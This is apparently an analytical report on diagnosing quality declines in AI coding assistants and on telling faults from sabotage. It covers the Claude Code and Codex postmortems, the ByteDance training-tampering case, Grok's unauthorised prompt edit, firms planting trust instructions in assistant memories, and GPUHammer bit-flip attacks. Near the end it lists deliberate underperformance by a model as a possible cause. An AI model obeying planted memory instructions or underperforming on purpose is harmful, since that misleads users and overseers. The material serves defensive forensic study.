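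Privacy rules also slowed the search. Engineers need an example of a conversation that went wrong to reproduce a bug, but Anthropic restricts when they can read users' conversations, especially ones not submitted as feedback. They therefore had to rely heavily on what users chose to send them.

Mike Hearn, commenting on the forum Hacker News, was surprised that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. InfoQ quotes his complaint that Anthropic's remedy was just to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is reasonable, since evaluations had just missed all three faults. A unit test comparing the approximate method with an exact one would have taken little effort. But the compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations, so the routine might well have passed a test on its own.

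### Codex, September to October 2025

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program on the user's computer that sends requests to a model on OpenAI's servers. Complaints about it increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5-Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) writes on behalf of the Codex team that the team saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use of the tool or in its main product metrics. The team investigated anyway and announced a plan on 24 October.

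OpenAI first improved the command that users type to send feedback, so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a piece of code on for some users and off for others, so Codex varied less from one user to another. Another 80 flags were due to be removed.

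A small group then spent a working week thinking up possible causes and testing them one by one. Each time, they either rejected the idea or fixed what they found.

| Suspect | How the team tested it | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Server hardware | Ran evaluations on each type, and looked for links between hardware and users leaving | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI withdrew |
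| Compaction | Ran evaluations with more and fewer compactions | Performance fell as the number rose |
| File editing | Read user reports | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which is risky if something interrupts it |
| Slow responses | Checked timing records and user reports | No general slowdown, but the model retried some tasks with longer and longer time limits |
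| Rules on which tokens the model may choose | Followed up answers that changed language halfway | A bug that affected under 0.25% of sessions |
| The software between Codex and the model | Reread over 100 code changes and compared the tokens sent by versions spanning months | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |
| Codex versions, web search and prompt changes | Ran evaluations on each | No decline |

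When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, Codex compacts it. Codex has the model write a summary, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. After several compactions, the model is working from summaries of summaries, so OpenAI changed the software to avoid this.

A growing share of Codex sessions used compaction, and users were connecting more outside tools. These were changes in how people used the product, so part of the decline may have been closer to distribution shift than to a bug. The team found no single large cause, only a combination of smaller problems and changing behaviour. It recommended simple setups and short conversations.

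That conclusion is believable, but the evidence for it is thin in places. Tibo gives almost no effect sizes. He does give a figure for the language bug, but it is far too small to explain much. Even if every affected session had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by at most a quarter of a percentage point. He also doesn't give complaint counts from before and after the fixes. Removing dozens of flags at once is a sensible way to simplify a system, but it couldn't have shown which flag was responsible, even if complaints had stopped the next day.

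The team's grounds for rejecting possible causes are also only as reliable as the evaluations behind them, and Anthropic's evaluations had missed three real faults a few weeks earlier. The list also omits an obvious possible cause, a change to the model itself. OpenAI told developers, in a note added on 23 September to *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), that it would regularly update the version of the model behind GPT-5-Codex. Tibo doesn't report comparing successive versions of the weights.

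### A fault the Codex team missed

In January 2026 an outside developer, John Zachary Fitch, found another problem and traced it, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, to a security measure that ran each time Codex started. The measure deleted certain environment variables, which are settings that can tell programs where to find shared software libraries. When Codex then ran a user's program, it sometimes couldn't find its fast mathematics library or the software for the graphics chip, and silently used a much slower alternative instead of crashing.

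The deletion happened before the main program began, so no logging could record it. It happened only in the versions OpenAI released to the public, not in the ones developers build for testing, and it did damage only on computers with particular arrangements of libraries. To test for it, Fitch printed one of the variables in an ordinary terminal and again from inside Codex. The two should have matched, but the second was empty. He then timed a calculation, which took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, or about 11 times as long.

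OpenAI's records support most of this. Fitch filed his report on 8 January, and the fix went in the next day. In the notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI thanks him for a detailed investigation and confirms slowdowns of "10x+", which fits the 11-times slowdown he measured. He also claims slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics chips, but he gives no separate timings for that work, and OpenAI doesn't mention those slowdowns in the release notes.

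Some of Fitch's other claims exaggerate his contribution a little, perhaps because his page is partly aimed at recruiters. He writes in one place that he "shipped the upstream fix", but the release notes credit an OpenAI developer with the code change and Fitch with the investigation. The note attached to OpenAI's fix also cites a second user's report of the problem. He also says that OpenAI's debugging team searched "for weeks" and gave up, but the dedicated effort Tibo describes lasted about one week.

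The fault can't explain how the complaints started, because Fitch dates the first affected release, version 0.43.0, to 1 October, about two weeks after complaints had begun to rise. OpenAI lists the change in the notes for the following version, 0.44.0, which would make it later still. The fault could still have added to the complaints in October. Fitch mentions timeouts among the symptoms, and the Codex team had noticed the model retrying tasks with ever longer time limits. The team attributed this to the model's persistence, but for some users the tools may really have been slow.

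The team had run evaluations on every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty ones, and found no decline. Presumably its test machines didn't have the library setups that caused the problem. Replaying a request through the right version of the software isn't enough to reproduce a fault that also depends on the user's computer.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic began investigating early that month, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problem. It traced the decline to three changes in the software around the model and published its findings on 23 April.

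| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

In the first change, Anthropic knowingly gave up some quality to shorten waits. It announced the change in the product and later added notices and a selector so users could choose more effort, but most stayed with the default.

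The caching bug came from a change meant to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. It also caches a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, but the copy expires after a period of inactivity. Anthropic decided that if a session had been idle for over an hour, the software should delete the old reasoning once. The cached copy would already have expired, and a shorter conversation would cost less to process again.

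A mistake in the code made the deletion happen on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept only its latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, it could lose the reasoning for its current task. The model continued working without its earlier reasoning, and users saw repetition and strange choices of tools.

They also complained that their usage allowances were running out faster than expected. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, because each deletion changed the conversation and made the cached copy useless. This second symptom helps distinguish the bug from lower reasoning effort, which could also make a model seem less intelligent but should use up an allowance more slowly.

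Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers. One ran only inside the company and changed how its servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

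Long-idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", are routine for some customers. Willison (2026) counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A test suite that starts a fresh session for every task would never trigger the fault, however many tasks it contained.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, so the company released it with the model on 16 April.

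The investigators found the problem by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time to see what each one did. They compared the results with those for the full prompt, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction in its 20 April release.

This is one of the cleaner tests in the three investigations, because only one line changes while the model, tasks and tools stay the same. But finding a small effect takes many runs. Suppose the coding company wanted to detect a fall from 80% to 77%, using separate tasks for each version of its prompt. It would need almost 3,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of finding the fall, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Running the same tasks on both versions would reduce that number, perhaps by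 a lot.

Testing many lines raises the risk of a false alarm, as daily checks do. Anthropic doesn't say how many lines it tested, how large the evaluation was or how uncertain the 3% is. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but in only one evaluation.

Anthropic adds that the instruction caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes. If so, removing the line fixed the problem but did not show that the line would be harmful in a different prompt.

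The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality. Gradual release makes it easier to identify what caused a decline. If a tenth of users get the new prompt first, the company can compare them with everyone else over the same days. A shift in what users ask for, or a fault that hits everyone, should affect both groups alike.

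### How separate faults came to look like one decline

In both Anthropic cases, several faults affected different users on different dates, but from outside they looked like a single, inconsistent decline, which misleads anyone looking for one cause. In April 2026, Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on the 7th, but the model stayed forgetful for users with long-idle sessions until the 10th. If those users had heard that reduced effort was the problem, they could reasonably have ruled it out when the forgetfulness continued.

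The coding company could make the same mistake with its own figures. Suppose three faults each lowered its pass rate by a little over three points. Repairing one would raise the rate from 80% to about 83%. With 500 fixes before the repair and 500 after it, chance could easily produce a gain of that size, so the team might reject a true cause and even undo a good repair. The team would do better to look at the groups each fault should affect, such as long-idle sessions or requests to one type of server, where the improvement would be larger.

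Investigators can also use dates to check whether an explanation is complete. Between 10 and 16 April, none of Anthropic's three changes should have affected a user with up-to-date software. A sharp fall in complaints during those six days would support the company's account. If complaints continued as before, a fourth cause would be more likely, though some users would still have been running the old version. Anthropic hasn't published complaint counts by date.

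### What user reports can show

User reports led the investigators to real faults in all three cases, while the companies' own tests looked normal. Thousands of customers try combinations of hardware, settings and habits that no test suite covers. Anthropic said it could find and fix the 2026 problems because people used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples, and it had also thanked users for detailed reports in 2025.

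But the number of complaints is a poor measure of how bad a problem is. Tibo writes that more people were using Codex, and using it more often. If use doubles while the failure rate stays the same, complaints should roughly double too. Publicity can also increase complaints, since users who have read that a model is getting worse may notice mistakes they would have ignored before. Complaints also mix different problems. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, some people describe a program that hangs and others a general loss of quality.

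A report is much more useful if someone else can reproduce the problem it describes. OpenAI could check Fitch's claim in minutes by printing a variable in two places. An engineer can test almost nothing in a complaint that Codex "feels slow" unless it comes with a record of the version, server and conversation, as it does with OpenAI's improved feedback command.

Users can also analyse their own records. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that the model had shifted from researching problems first towards editing straight away, and its reasoning had become shallower. Both changes are consistent with lower reasoning effort and deleted reasoning. Anthropic's findings don't confirm everything in her audit, but the audit is far better evidence than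 angry posts because it measures what the model did.

InfoQ reads too much into another user's improved results when it takes them as validation of Anthropic's diagnosis. The user said on Reddit that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and that a script he wrote to counter them improved the output. But the script targeted five kinds of failure and ran before every edit, so it might have helped whatever the cause was.

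### Users' doubts and the companies' replies

Many users didn't believe Anthropic's explanation in April 2026, or thought it was incomplete. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that some felt "gaslit". By her account, the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some changes for users' benefit, and only later acknowledged the three missteps. Others suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality because it was short of computing power.

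Anthropic replied that the problems had "specific technical causes that we documented in full", and that it doesn't purposely degrade its models. It acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure and that computing power was scarce across the industry.

The shortage theory and Anthropic's explanation could both be true. A company under pressure to save computing power has more reason to lower the default effort or trim idle sessions, and such changes can go wrong. One commenter on Hacker News suspected that "latency" was an excuse for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, answered that a user returning to a very long conversation after an hour could use up a significant part of their allowance on the next message. Trimming the conversation would preserve the user's allowance and also save the company money, so the benefit to users doesn't rule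 out a cost motive.

Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models also depends on what counts as degrading. A customer who cared only about code quality could fairly call the lower default effort intentional degradation. In June, Anthropic announced, and soon revised, hidden limits on help with developing language models, and these were plainly intentional too.

The size of the decline is also unsettled. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's only published figure is the 3% drop from the prompt line. The figures are compatible because Kennedy's team counted defects and security problems as well as completed tasks, and the 3% covers only one of the three changes. But nobody outside the company can add up the three effects to check whether they explain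 what users saw. Reddit users also pointed out that Anthropic's account doesn't mention how often Claude Code hands work to the smaller Haiku model.

Similar doubts had followed the 2025 postmortem. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, appreciated its detail but called it "the minimum level of transparency", while Willison was glad to see so much published. Outsiders could do little to check it, because the faults were on Anthropic's servers. Codex was easier to check because the program that runs on users' computers is open source. Fitch could therefore trace the slowdown to a single code change that OpenAI's team had missed.

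### Whether anyone looked for sabotage

None of the three postmortems explains how the investigators ruled out hostile action. Anthropic denies its customers' accusation that it reduced quality on purpose, but neither it nor OpenAI discusses the possibility of an outside attacker, a malicious employee or a model that was deliberately underperforming. The companies may have checked for all of these and not said so, since describing security checks can help an attacker.

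The omission matters less for the faults they did find. Each came from an identifiable change, through a mechanism that fits the symptoms, and most were repaired. If a routing error explains why some users got worse answers, we don't need an attacker to explain them. An insider could still have introduced such an error deliberately, but only evidence about who made the change and why could show that.

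The clearest evidence about intent comes from Fitch's case, in which a security measure meant to make Codex harder to attack slowed down some users. In the note attached to its fix, OpenAI explains that it had added the measure as a precaution, not in response to any known attack. A saboteur could write a similar note, but an innocent explanation is much more likely because the original change was public, its stated purpose made sense, and OpenAI kept the same protection in another program where it did no harm.

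The main Codex investigation leaves more room for doubt because the team never found a large cause. Many small problems, a growing number of users and more complicated setups could plausibly produce the same complaints, so the lack of a large cause doesn't point to sabotage. But whatever part of the decline the team couldn't explain could have had any cause, including one that nobody looked for.

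The coding company's security team also shouldn't use these cases to estimate how rare sabotage is. Even if the three investigations had been picked at random, finding no attack in any of them would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with attacks causing up to 63% of such declines. They weren't random, because the companies chose which investigations to publish, and a company that had found an intruder might have had legal or security reasons to say much less.

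## Cases where the harm was deliberate

In 2024, engineers at ByteDance spent months treating failures as ordinary faults before they found altered code and concluded that a colleague was responsible. A few other deliberate acts have come to light, and in most of them the model's output was very little help in identifying the person or company responsible.

### ByteDance, 2024

In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously" interfering with the training of AI models. Posts on Chinese social media had put the damage at up to $10 million, according to Rogelberg (2024) in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*. ByteDance said that such figures and a claim that 8,000 graphics chips were involved were seriously exaggerated, and that its commercial projects and large models were unharmed. An internal memo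 from November alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared out resources, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The company sued him for 8 million yuan in damages, Mo and Goh reported for Reuters.

These models were still in training, so no customer saw them get worse. But the engineers had the same problem as the coding company.

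In 2024, the intern, Tian Keyu, repeatedly denied involvement, according to TechNode. In October 2026 he told a podcast that he had stopped another intern's programs. Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a long statement that contradicts much of what he said. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) presents both accounts in *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026).

| | ByteDance, 2024 | Former colleagues, 2026 | Tian, 2026 |
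|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 | About ten days |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training runs | Altered shared software, damaged weights and stopped processes | Stopped or froze programs about five times |
| Whose work | One research project | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku | One other intern's |
| Why | Unhappy with the sharing of resources | His own project was short of chips | The other intern was stopping colleagues' programs |

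### Why the failures looked like faults

The colleagues trace the trouble back to LlamaGen, a small image-generation project that used the weights of an existing language model and got inexplicably poor results. The project's author eventually downloaded a fresh copy of the weights, which fixed the problem, but nobody found out what was wrong with the old copy. The colleagues now say that Tian had added random noise to it while keeping the overall size of the numbers the same, so checking their overall size would not have revealed the change. Switching to a trusted copy had located the fault, but once the project was working again, there was no obvious reason to investigate further.

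Goku, a video project that started in April, had much worse trouble. According to the colleagues, its training at first broke down every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours at a time. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock.

Large training runs often break down without sabotage. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, a figure cited by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅) in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026). That is about one every three hours. If Goku ran on 800 chips, each as reliable as Meta's, the team should have expected an interruption every two or three days, which is close to what it saw at first. The later rate was more than 20 times too high to be explained this way, but a software bug could still have caused it.

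There were other reasons to suspect the hardware. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reports that one machine in a hundred would produce wild numbers during a run, then pass every test when engineers examined it alone. No other account gives this detail, so it should be treated with some caution. If it's right, the machine behaved just like one with an accidental hardware defect.

An intermittent fault also makes useless repairs look effective. If a run crashes at random once every two days on average, it has about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of going a full day without a crash after a repair that does nothing. At one crash every two and a half hours, that chance is below 1 in 10,000. Once the crashes became frequent, the team should therefore have been able to reject bad repairs quickly, unless somebody was holding back the attacks after each repair.

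The colleagues allege something close to this. They say Tian was in the group chat where engineers discussed the failures, attended the meetings, and changed his code to suit whatever they planned to check next. Anonymous social media posts had already claimed in October 2024 that he attended meetings while "pretending to be clueless". In December 2024, an unsigned web page, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, repeated the claim about meetings and added that he adapted his code. The colleagues' 2026 statement is better evidence because it has names attached, but all three accounts could come from the same few people. ByteDance's published statements don't make the claim. If the claim is true, Tian knew which tests were coming, which most saboteurs don't.

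### How they identified him

The colleagues also gave the fullest public account of how Tian came under suspicion. On the morning of 30 July 2024, an engineer investigating one machine found that somebody had altered its copy of PyTorch. The altered code shuffles training data and divides it among the chips. It should give the same result whenever a run starts from the same settings, but the change made the result depend on the exact time, so no run could be repeated. A bitwise comparison like OpGuard's would probably have exposed this early, because even two runs on the same altered software would have read different data.

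The team checked the machine's login records and found that Tian was the only person besides its owner who had logged in. He said he had wanted to study the code. The team had no other evidence against him and stopped pursuing the matter for the day. On 31 July another colleague found scripts in Tian's personal directory that looked designed to disrupt training. Everyone working on the failures stopped to compare the scripts with the previous months' problems. ByteDance's security staff then questioned him, and the company dismissed him in August.

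The login record cut a long list of possible suspects to two accounts, but it didn't show who had edited the file. The unsigned web page says the changes were made inside software containers that the team's version control didn't track, so there was no ordinary record of the edit. The 2026 statement adds that an installation script restored the altered files' old dates, which would have misled anyone who sorted the files by modification date.

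The scripts are stronger evidence, if they are genuine and match the failures. A program that only stopped one intern's jobs wouldn't need to alter how a shared library shuffles data. Ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元* (2026) checked three named witnesses and found that they had all been interns at ByteDance, two of them joint first authors on Goku. They were in a position to know, but they also believe Tian wrecked months of their work. No independent examiner has published an analysis of the files, and by mid-October 2026 Tian had not publicly answered the witnesses' technical claims.

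The colleagues' account also doesn't quite match ByteDance's. The company presumably had the fullest logs, yet it alleged two months of interference, while they allege nearly five. It may have alleged only what it thought it could prove. The motive they give doesn't quite fit their timeline either. They say Goku had about as many chips as Tian's own project until June, when management began to favour Goku, but they date his move towards attacking Goku to May or earlier. He could have seen the change coming. Tian denies ever being short of chips.

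Tian's account has changed more. According to Huxiu, a screenshot that circulated in October 2024 showed him saying that another person had altered the code and blamed him for it. In 2026 he said he had never blamed anyone else and had never denied what he did.

The court has ruled, but the text of the ruling isn't public. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to Ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as his wages plus ByteDance's legal costs, so the wages may be counted differently in the two accounts. The court rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open in mid-October 2026.

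The smaller award doesn't mean the court found the tampering minor. A court can reject a damages claim because the company failed to prove the act or because it failed to prove what the act cost, and outsiders can't tell which applied here without the text of the judgment. The breach of contract doesn't confirm the colleagues' version either, since stopping another intern's jobs five times could also be a breach.

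### Grok's altered prompt

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated topics. To a user it looked like a glitch. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's usual review, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

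The model's behaviour had changed, but there was no sign of a general loss of ability. If the same thing happened to the coding company's assistant, it might add a political remark to every fix and still pass 90% of its tests.

A prompt is a short piece of text, so a change to it is much easier to trace than a change to weights. A good change record would include the old and new wording, the account that made the edit, the time, and whether anyone approved it. Investigators could restore the old wording and see whether the strange answers stopped. They could also check whether those answers began when the edit took effect.

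The record would be weaker evidence of motive, because it identifies an account, which somebody else may have been using, and doesn't show what the person hoped to achieve. People can also make edits that break the rules without meaning harm. In February 2025, Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said an employee had made the change without asking, thinking it would help.

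Outsiders have only xAI's summary of its records of the May incident. The company didn't name the person or publish the log. It started publishing Grok's prompts so people could see later changes, though the servers could be running a different prompt from the published one.

Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a faulty code update that had been live for 16 hours. The two incidents looked fairly similar from outside, since both started suddenly and involved offensive political content. xAI called the first an unauthorised change and the second a mistake, and the public has to rely on the company's account to tell them apart.

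### Companies that planted memories

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that businesses were trying to plant favourable instructions in the memories of AI assistants. According to Ahad and colleagues, the researchers counted 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days. Many attempts used buttons on web pages that offered to summarise the page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request that also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

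The user might later notice only that the assistant kept recommending one firm, which could easily be a quirk of the model's training or a sign that the firm is good. Microsoft recognised the activity from the links themselves, which led to AI assistants and included wording about remembering a source or trusting it in future conversations.

The evidence of intent is unusually good here because an instruction to recommend a firm has to name it, so the planted text identified who stood to gain. A rival could plant such text to embarrass a competitor, but that seems unlikely because the text might bring the competitor business instead. Someone who wanted the assistant to give worse answers would not need to name anyone.

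Microsoft counted attempts, so its figure doesn't show how many assistants stored the instructions or gave different advice because of them. It also covers only attempts with recognisable wording. In the laboratory, Ahad and colleagues planted documents written to read like company policy, and a filter trained to spot poisoned memories let 65 of 70 through. A company that disguised its instructions as carefully could well have escaped Microsoft's count.

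### Damage that looks like wear or bad hardware

The proof of an attack at Natanz came from software, not from the broken centrifuges. In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. Over the following months, analysts worked out that it did damage only where it found industrial controllers set up in a particular way. The layout in its code matched Natanz, where Iran ran centrifuges in groups of 164. Stuxnet also showed operators recordings of normal readings while it attacked the machines.

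A worn bearing doesn't produce a false display, so the false display established that the harm was intended, but not who was responsible. Journalists later named the United States and Israel, relying largely on unnamed officials, and neither government has officially confirmed its involvement.

An attack on an AI system could similarly be mistaken for a hardware fault. In 2025 Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, demonstrated an attack called GPUHammer, in which one program on a graphics chip causes errors in another program's memory. Flipping a single bit in an image classifier's weights cut its accuracy from about 80% to about 0.1%. The file on disk was unchanged, so reloading the model would fix the problem, and an engineer might reasonably blame a passing hardware error.

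At the coding company, such an attack on one server would ruin nearly every fix that server produced. The infrastructure team could find the server quickly by charting each server separately, but would then have to determine whether its memory had been attacked or had failed on its own.

Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits and counts the repairs, so the attack does no damage and a burst of corrections appears in the log. On the card used in the Toronto experiment, the owner has to switch this protection on, and it can slow a model by up to 10%. Without it, there may be no record of the attack. The attacker in that experiment also had to run a program on the same chip as the victim, so an investigator would want to know who else was using the chip each time the model went wrong.

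The pattern of errors can be informative, but it's easy to misread if the team investigates only when accuracy collapses. Suppose the weights are 16-bit numbers and only one of the 16 bits does serious damage when it flips. The team will then see only flips in that bit, even if flips are random. Five random flips in a row would all hit that bit only about once in a million times, so the team could mistake what it sees for strong evidence of an attack. To avoid this, it needs a record of the harmless flips as well.

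### What carried each attribution

| Case | What suggested a deliberate act | What pointed to somebody | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Altered library code, scripts matching past failures | Login records, a personal directory | Failed runs that looked like faults |
| Grok | A prompt edit that skipped review | Internal records, if xAI's account is right | Replies that showed the topic of the edit |
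| Planted memories | Instructions to trust a firm | The firm's name in the text | Nothing that Microsoft needed |
| Stuxnet | Code written for one plant, false readings | Unnamed officials | No AI model involved |

Where access records existed, they narrowed the list of suspects more than any other evidence did. They are most useful for ruling people out. If an account was never used to access a machine, and nobody could have reached the machine any other way, the account's owner probably didn't alter the files there.

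Timing and repeated targeting are weaker evidence of sabotage than they seem. If most failures hit the coding company's largest customer, that may be only because it sends the most requests, so the team has to compare failures per request. At ByteDance, Goku was a large and growing project, so it would have had more crashes than smaller projects even without sabotage.

Motive is even weaker evidence. In a team short of chips, plenty of people will resent how the chips are shared out, and nearly all of them will do nothing about it. A motive helps explain an act once other evidence has pointed to someone, but it is a poor way to choose a suspect. It was more useful in the Microsoft case because the text identified who would benefit.

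What people did afterwards can also be evidence of intent. A person who broke something by accident will usually say so when colleagues spend weeks looking for the cause. If Tian's ByteDance colleagues are right that he sat through the meetings about the problem and kept adjusting his code, that is much better evidence of intent than any quarrel over chips, though it is also one of the claims outsiders are least able to check.

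### Why the known cases mislead

Sabotage that successfully imitates a fault is recorded as a fault. LlamaGen is a good example, if the colleagues' account is true. For four months, people thought the damaged weights were just a bad file that somebody had replaced, and they would have gone on thinking so if an engineer hadn't opened the right container in July.

We can therefore learn more from the known cases about how saboteurs get caught than about how many there are. The alleged attacks at ByteDance went on for weeks or months, and somebody left the scripts where a colleague could find them. A person who damaged a single file once and deleted the script would be far harder to catch. Some cases also stay private. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after rumours had spread.

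Investigators can also mistake ordinary failures for sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 performance drops are sabotage and investigators recognise five of them. If they also wrongly blame an attacker for 1% of the other 980, they add about ten false cases. The files then list 15 attacks, two thirds of which never happened, and list 15 real attacks as bugs. Scaling up the number of known cases would therefore give a bad estimate of how many attacks occurred.

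A company could test how well its investigators recognize disguised sabotage by secretly planting faults in a test copy of its system, some of them attacks made to look like bugs and others ordinary bugs, and asking the investigators to tell them apart. If they caught three of 12 disguised attacks, the detection rate would be 25%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Real saboteurs may be better or worse at disguising attacks than the company's own staff.

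## The records an investigator needs

The login records at ByteDance were useful only because the machine was keeping them before anyone suspected sabotage. Investigators usually can't recreate such evidence later, so the coding company has to decide, while its assistant still works well, what to record and how to stop a saboteur from rewriting the records.

### What disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears. They adapted this "order of volatility" from a guideline that advises investigators to copy an ordinary computer's working memory before its disks. They proposed the scheme in a position paper, and nobody has tested it on a set of real investigations.

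| Order | Evidence | What it takes to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory on the AI chips, including the model's intermediate results | Instruments installed before the incident, and rarely possible even then |
| 2 | The full assembled prompt | Software that saves it as the model receives it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A recorder that is already running |
| 4 | Working memory of the serving software | A memory copy, which current tools read poorly |
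| 5 | Serving logs | Logging that somebody switched on |
| 6 | The retrieval store | A dated snapshot, because the store keeps changing |
| 7 | Saved records of an agent's actions, and its memory | A harness that saves them |
| 8 | Weights | Access to the provider's files |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the model was made | The original developer's cooperation |

The assembled prompt is everything the model receives for one request. Unless something saves it, it is usually lost when the request ends.

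Their rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. The coding company should therefore save its prompts and logs before negotiating with the provider over training data.

A continuing decline is a little easier to investigate than a single accident because it keeps producing evidence. If 20 of every 100 fixes the model attempts each day still fail, a team that starts recording today will have about 20 failing prompts by tomorrow. But the team can't recover prompts from the months before the decline for comparison, and a saboteur who notices the recording may stop.

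### Why the best evidence is often out of reach

The records in the last two rows of the table are the most durable and often hold the best evidence of poisoning. The provider usually keeps them, while the customer who suffers the harm has only logs and prompts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this mismatch an inversion. It occurs in their invented case of the financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product.

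The provider can blame poisoned training examples with high confidence. The advisory firm can test its retrieval store and confirm that its policy checks ran as configured, but it has only medium confidence about how the harm happened. The regulator saved transcripts and the version names it was given, then learned that the provider had already updated the model. It has low confidence in its conclusion because the model it can test may not be the one that caused the harm.

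These levels describe what each party can access, but not whether it will report honestly. The provider reaches the most confident conclusion, but it also has the most to lose, and the other two parties can't check its work. Its methods are also fallible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that techniques for tracing behaviour to training data give indications rather than automatic proof, and are often approximate in large models.

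Who holds the best evidence also depends on the cause. If a harness release cut answers short, or somebody planted a page in the retrieval store, the coding company already controls the best evidence. It needs the provider mainly for faults in the weights, the routing or the servers. There is no standard procedure for getting evidence from the provider, so the company would do well to agree on one in its contract, including how long the provider will keep routing and hardware identifiers for its requests. OpenAI could trace complaints about Codex to particular hardware only after it had improved its feedback command to record which hardware served a request.

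### Which records bear on which cause

The table below shows which records would help confirm or exclude each cause. A hash, which appears in the fourth row, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character.

| Cause | Records to check | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug or unannounced change | Model and configuration versions, routing and hardware identifiers, change log | Failures cluster on one version or server and begin when it goes live | The same versions and servers worked well in the good months |
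| Covariate shift | Requests from before and after the drop, stored evaluation outputs | The mix of requests changed, and old requests still pass | The mix stayed the same |
| Concept shift | Stored evaluation outputs, dated copies of the tests | Saved answers that used to pass now fail | Saved answers still pass today's tests |
| Poisoned training data | Hashes of weights and datasets, training records | New weights went live, and their training data includes examples nobody approved | The weights haven't changed, and the failing requests share no new phrase |
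| Poisoned retrieval store or memory | Full assembled prompts, snapshots of the store and memory, access logs | Failing prompts contain a recently added page or note, and removing it helps | Failing prompts contain nothing new from the store or memory |
| Deliberate underperformance | Full assembled prompts, stored evaluation outputs | Failing prompts share a reason to do badly, and removing it helps | Failures are just as common without any such reason |

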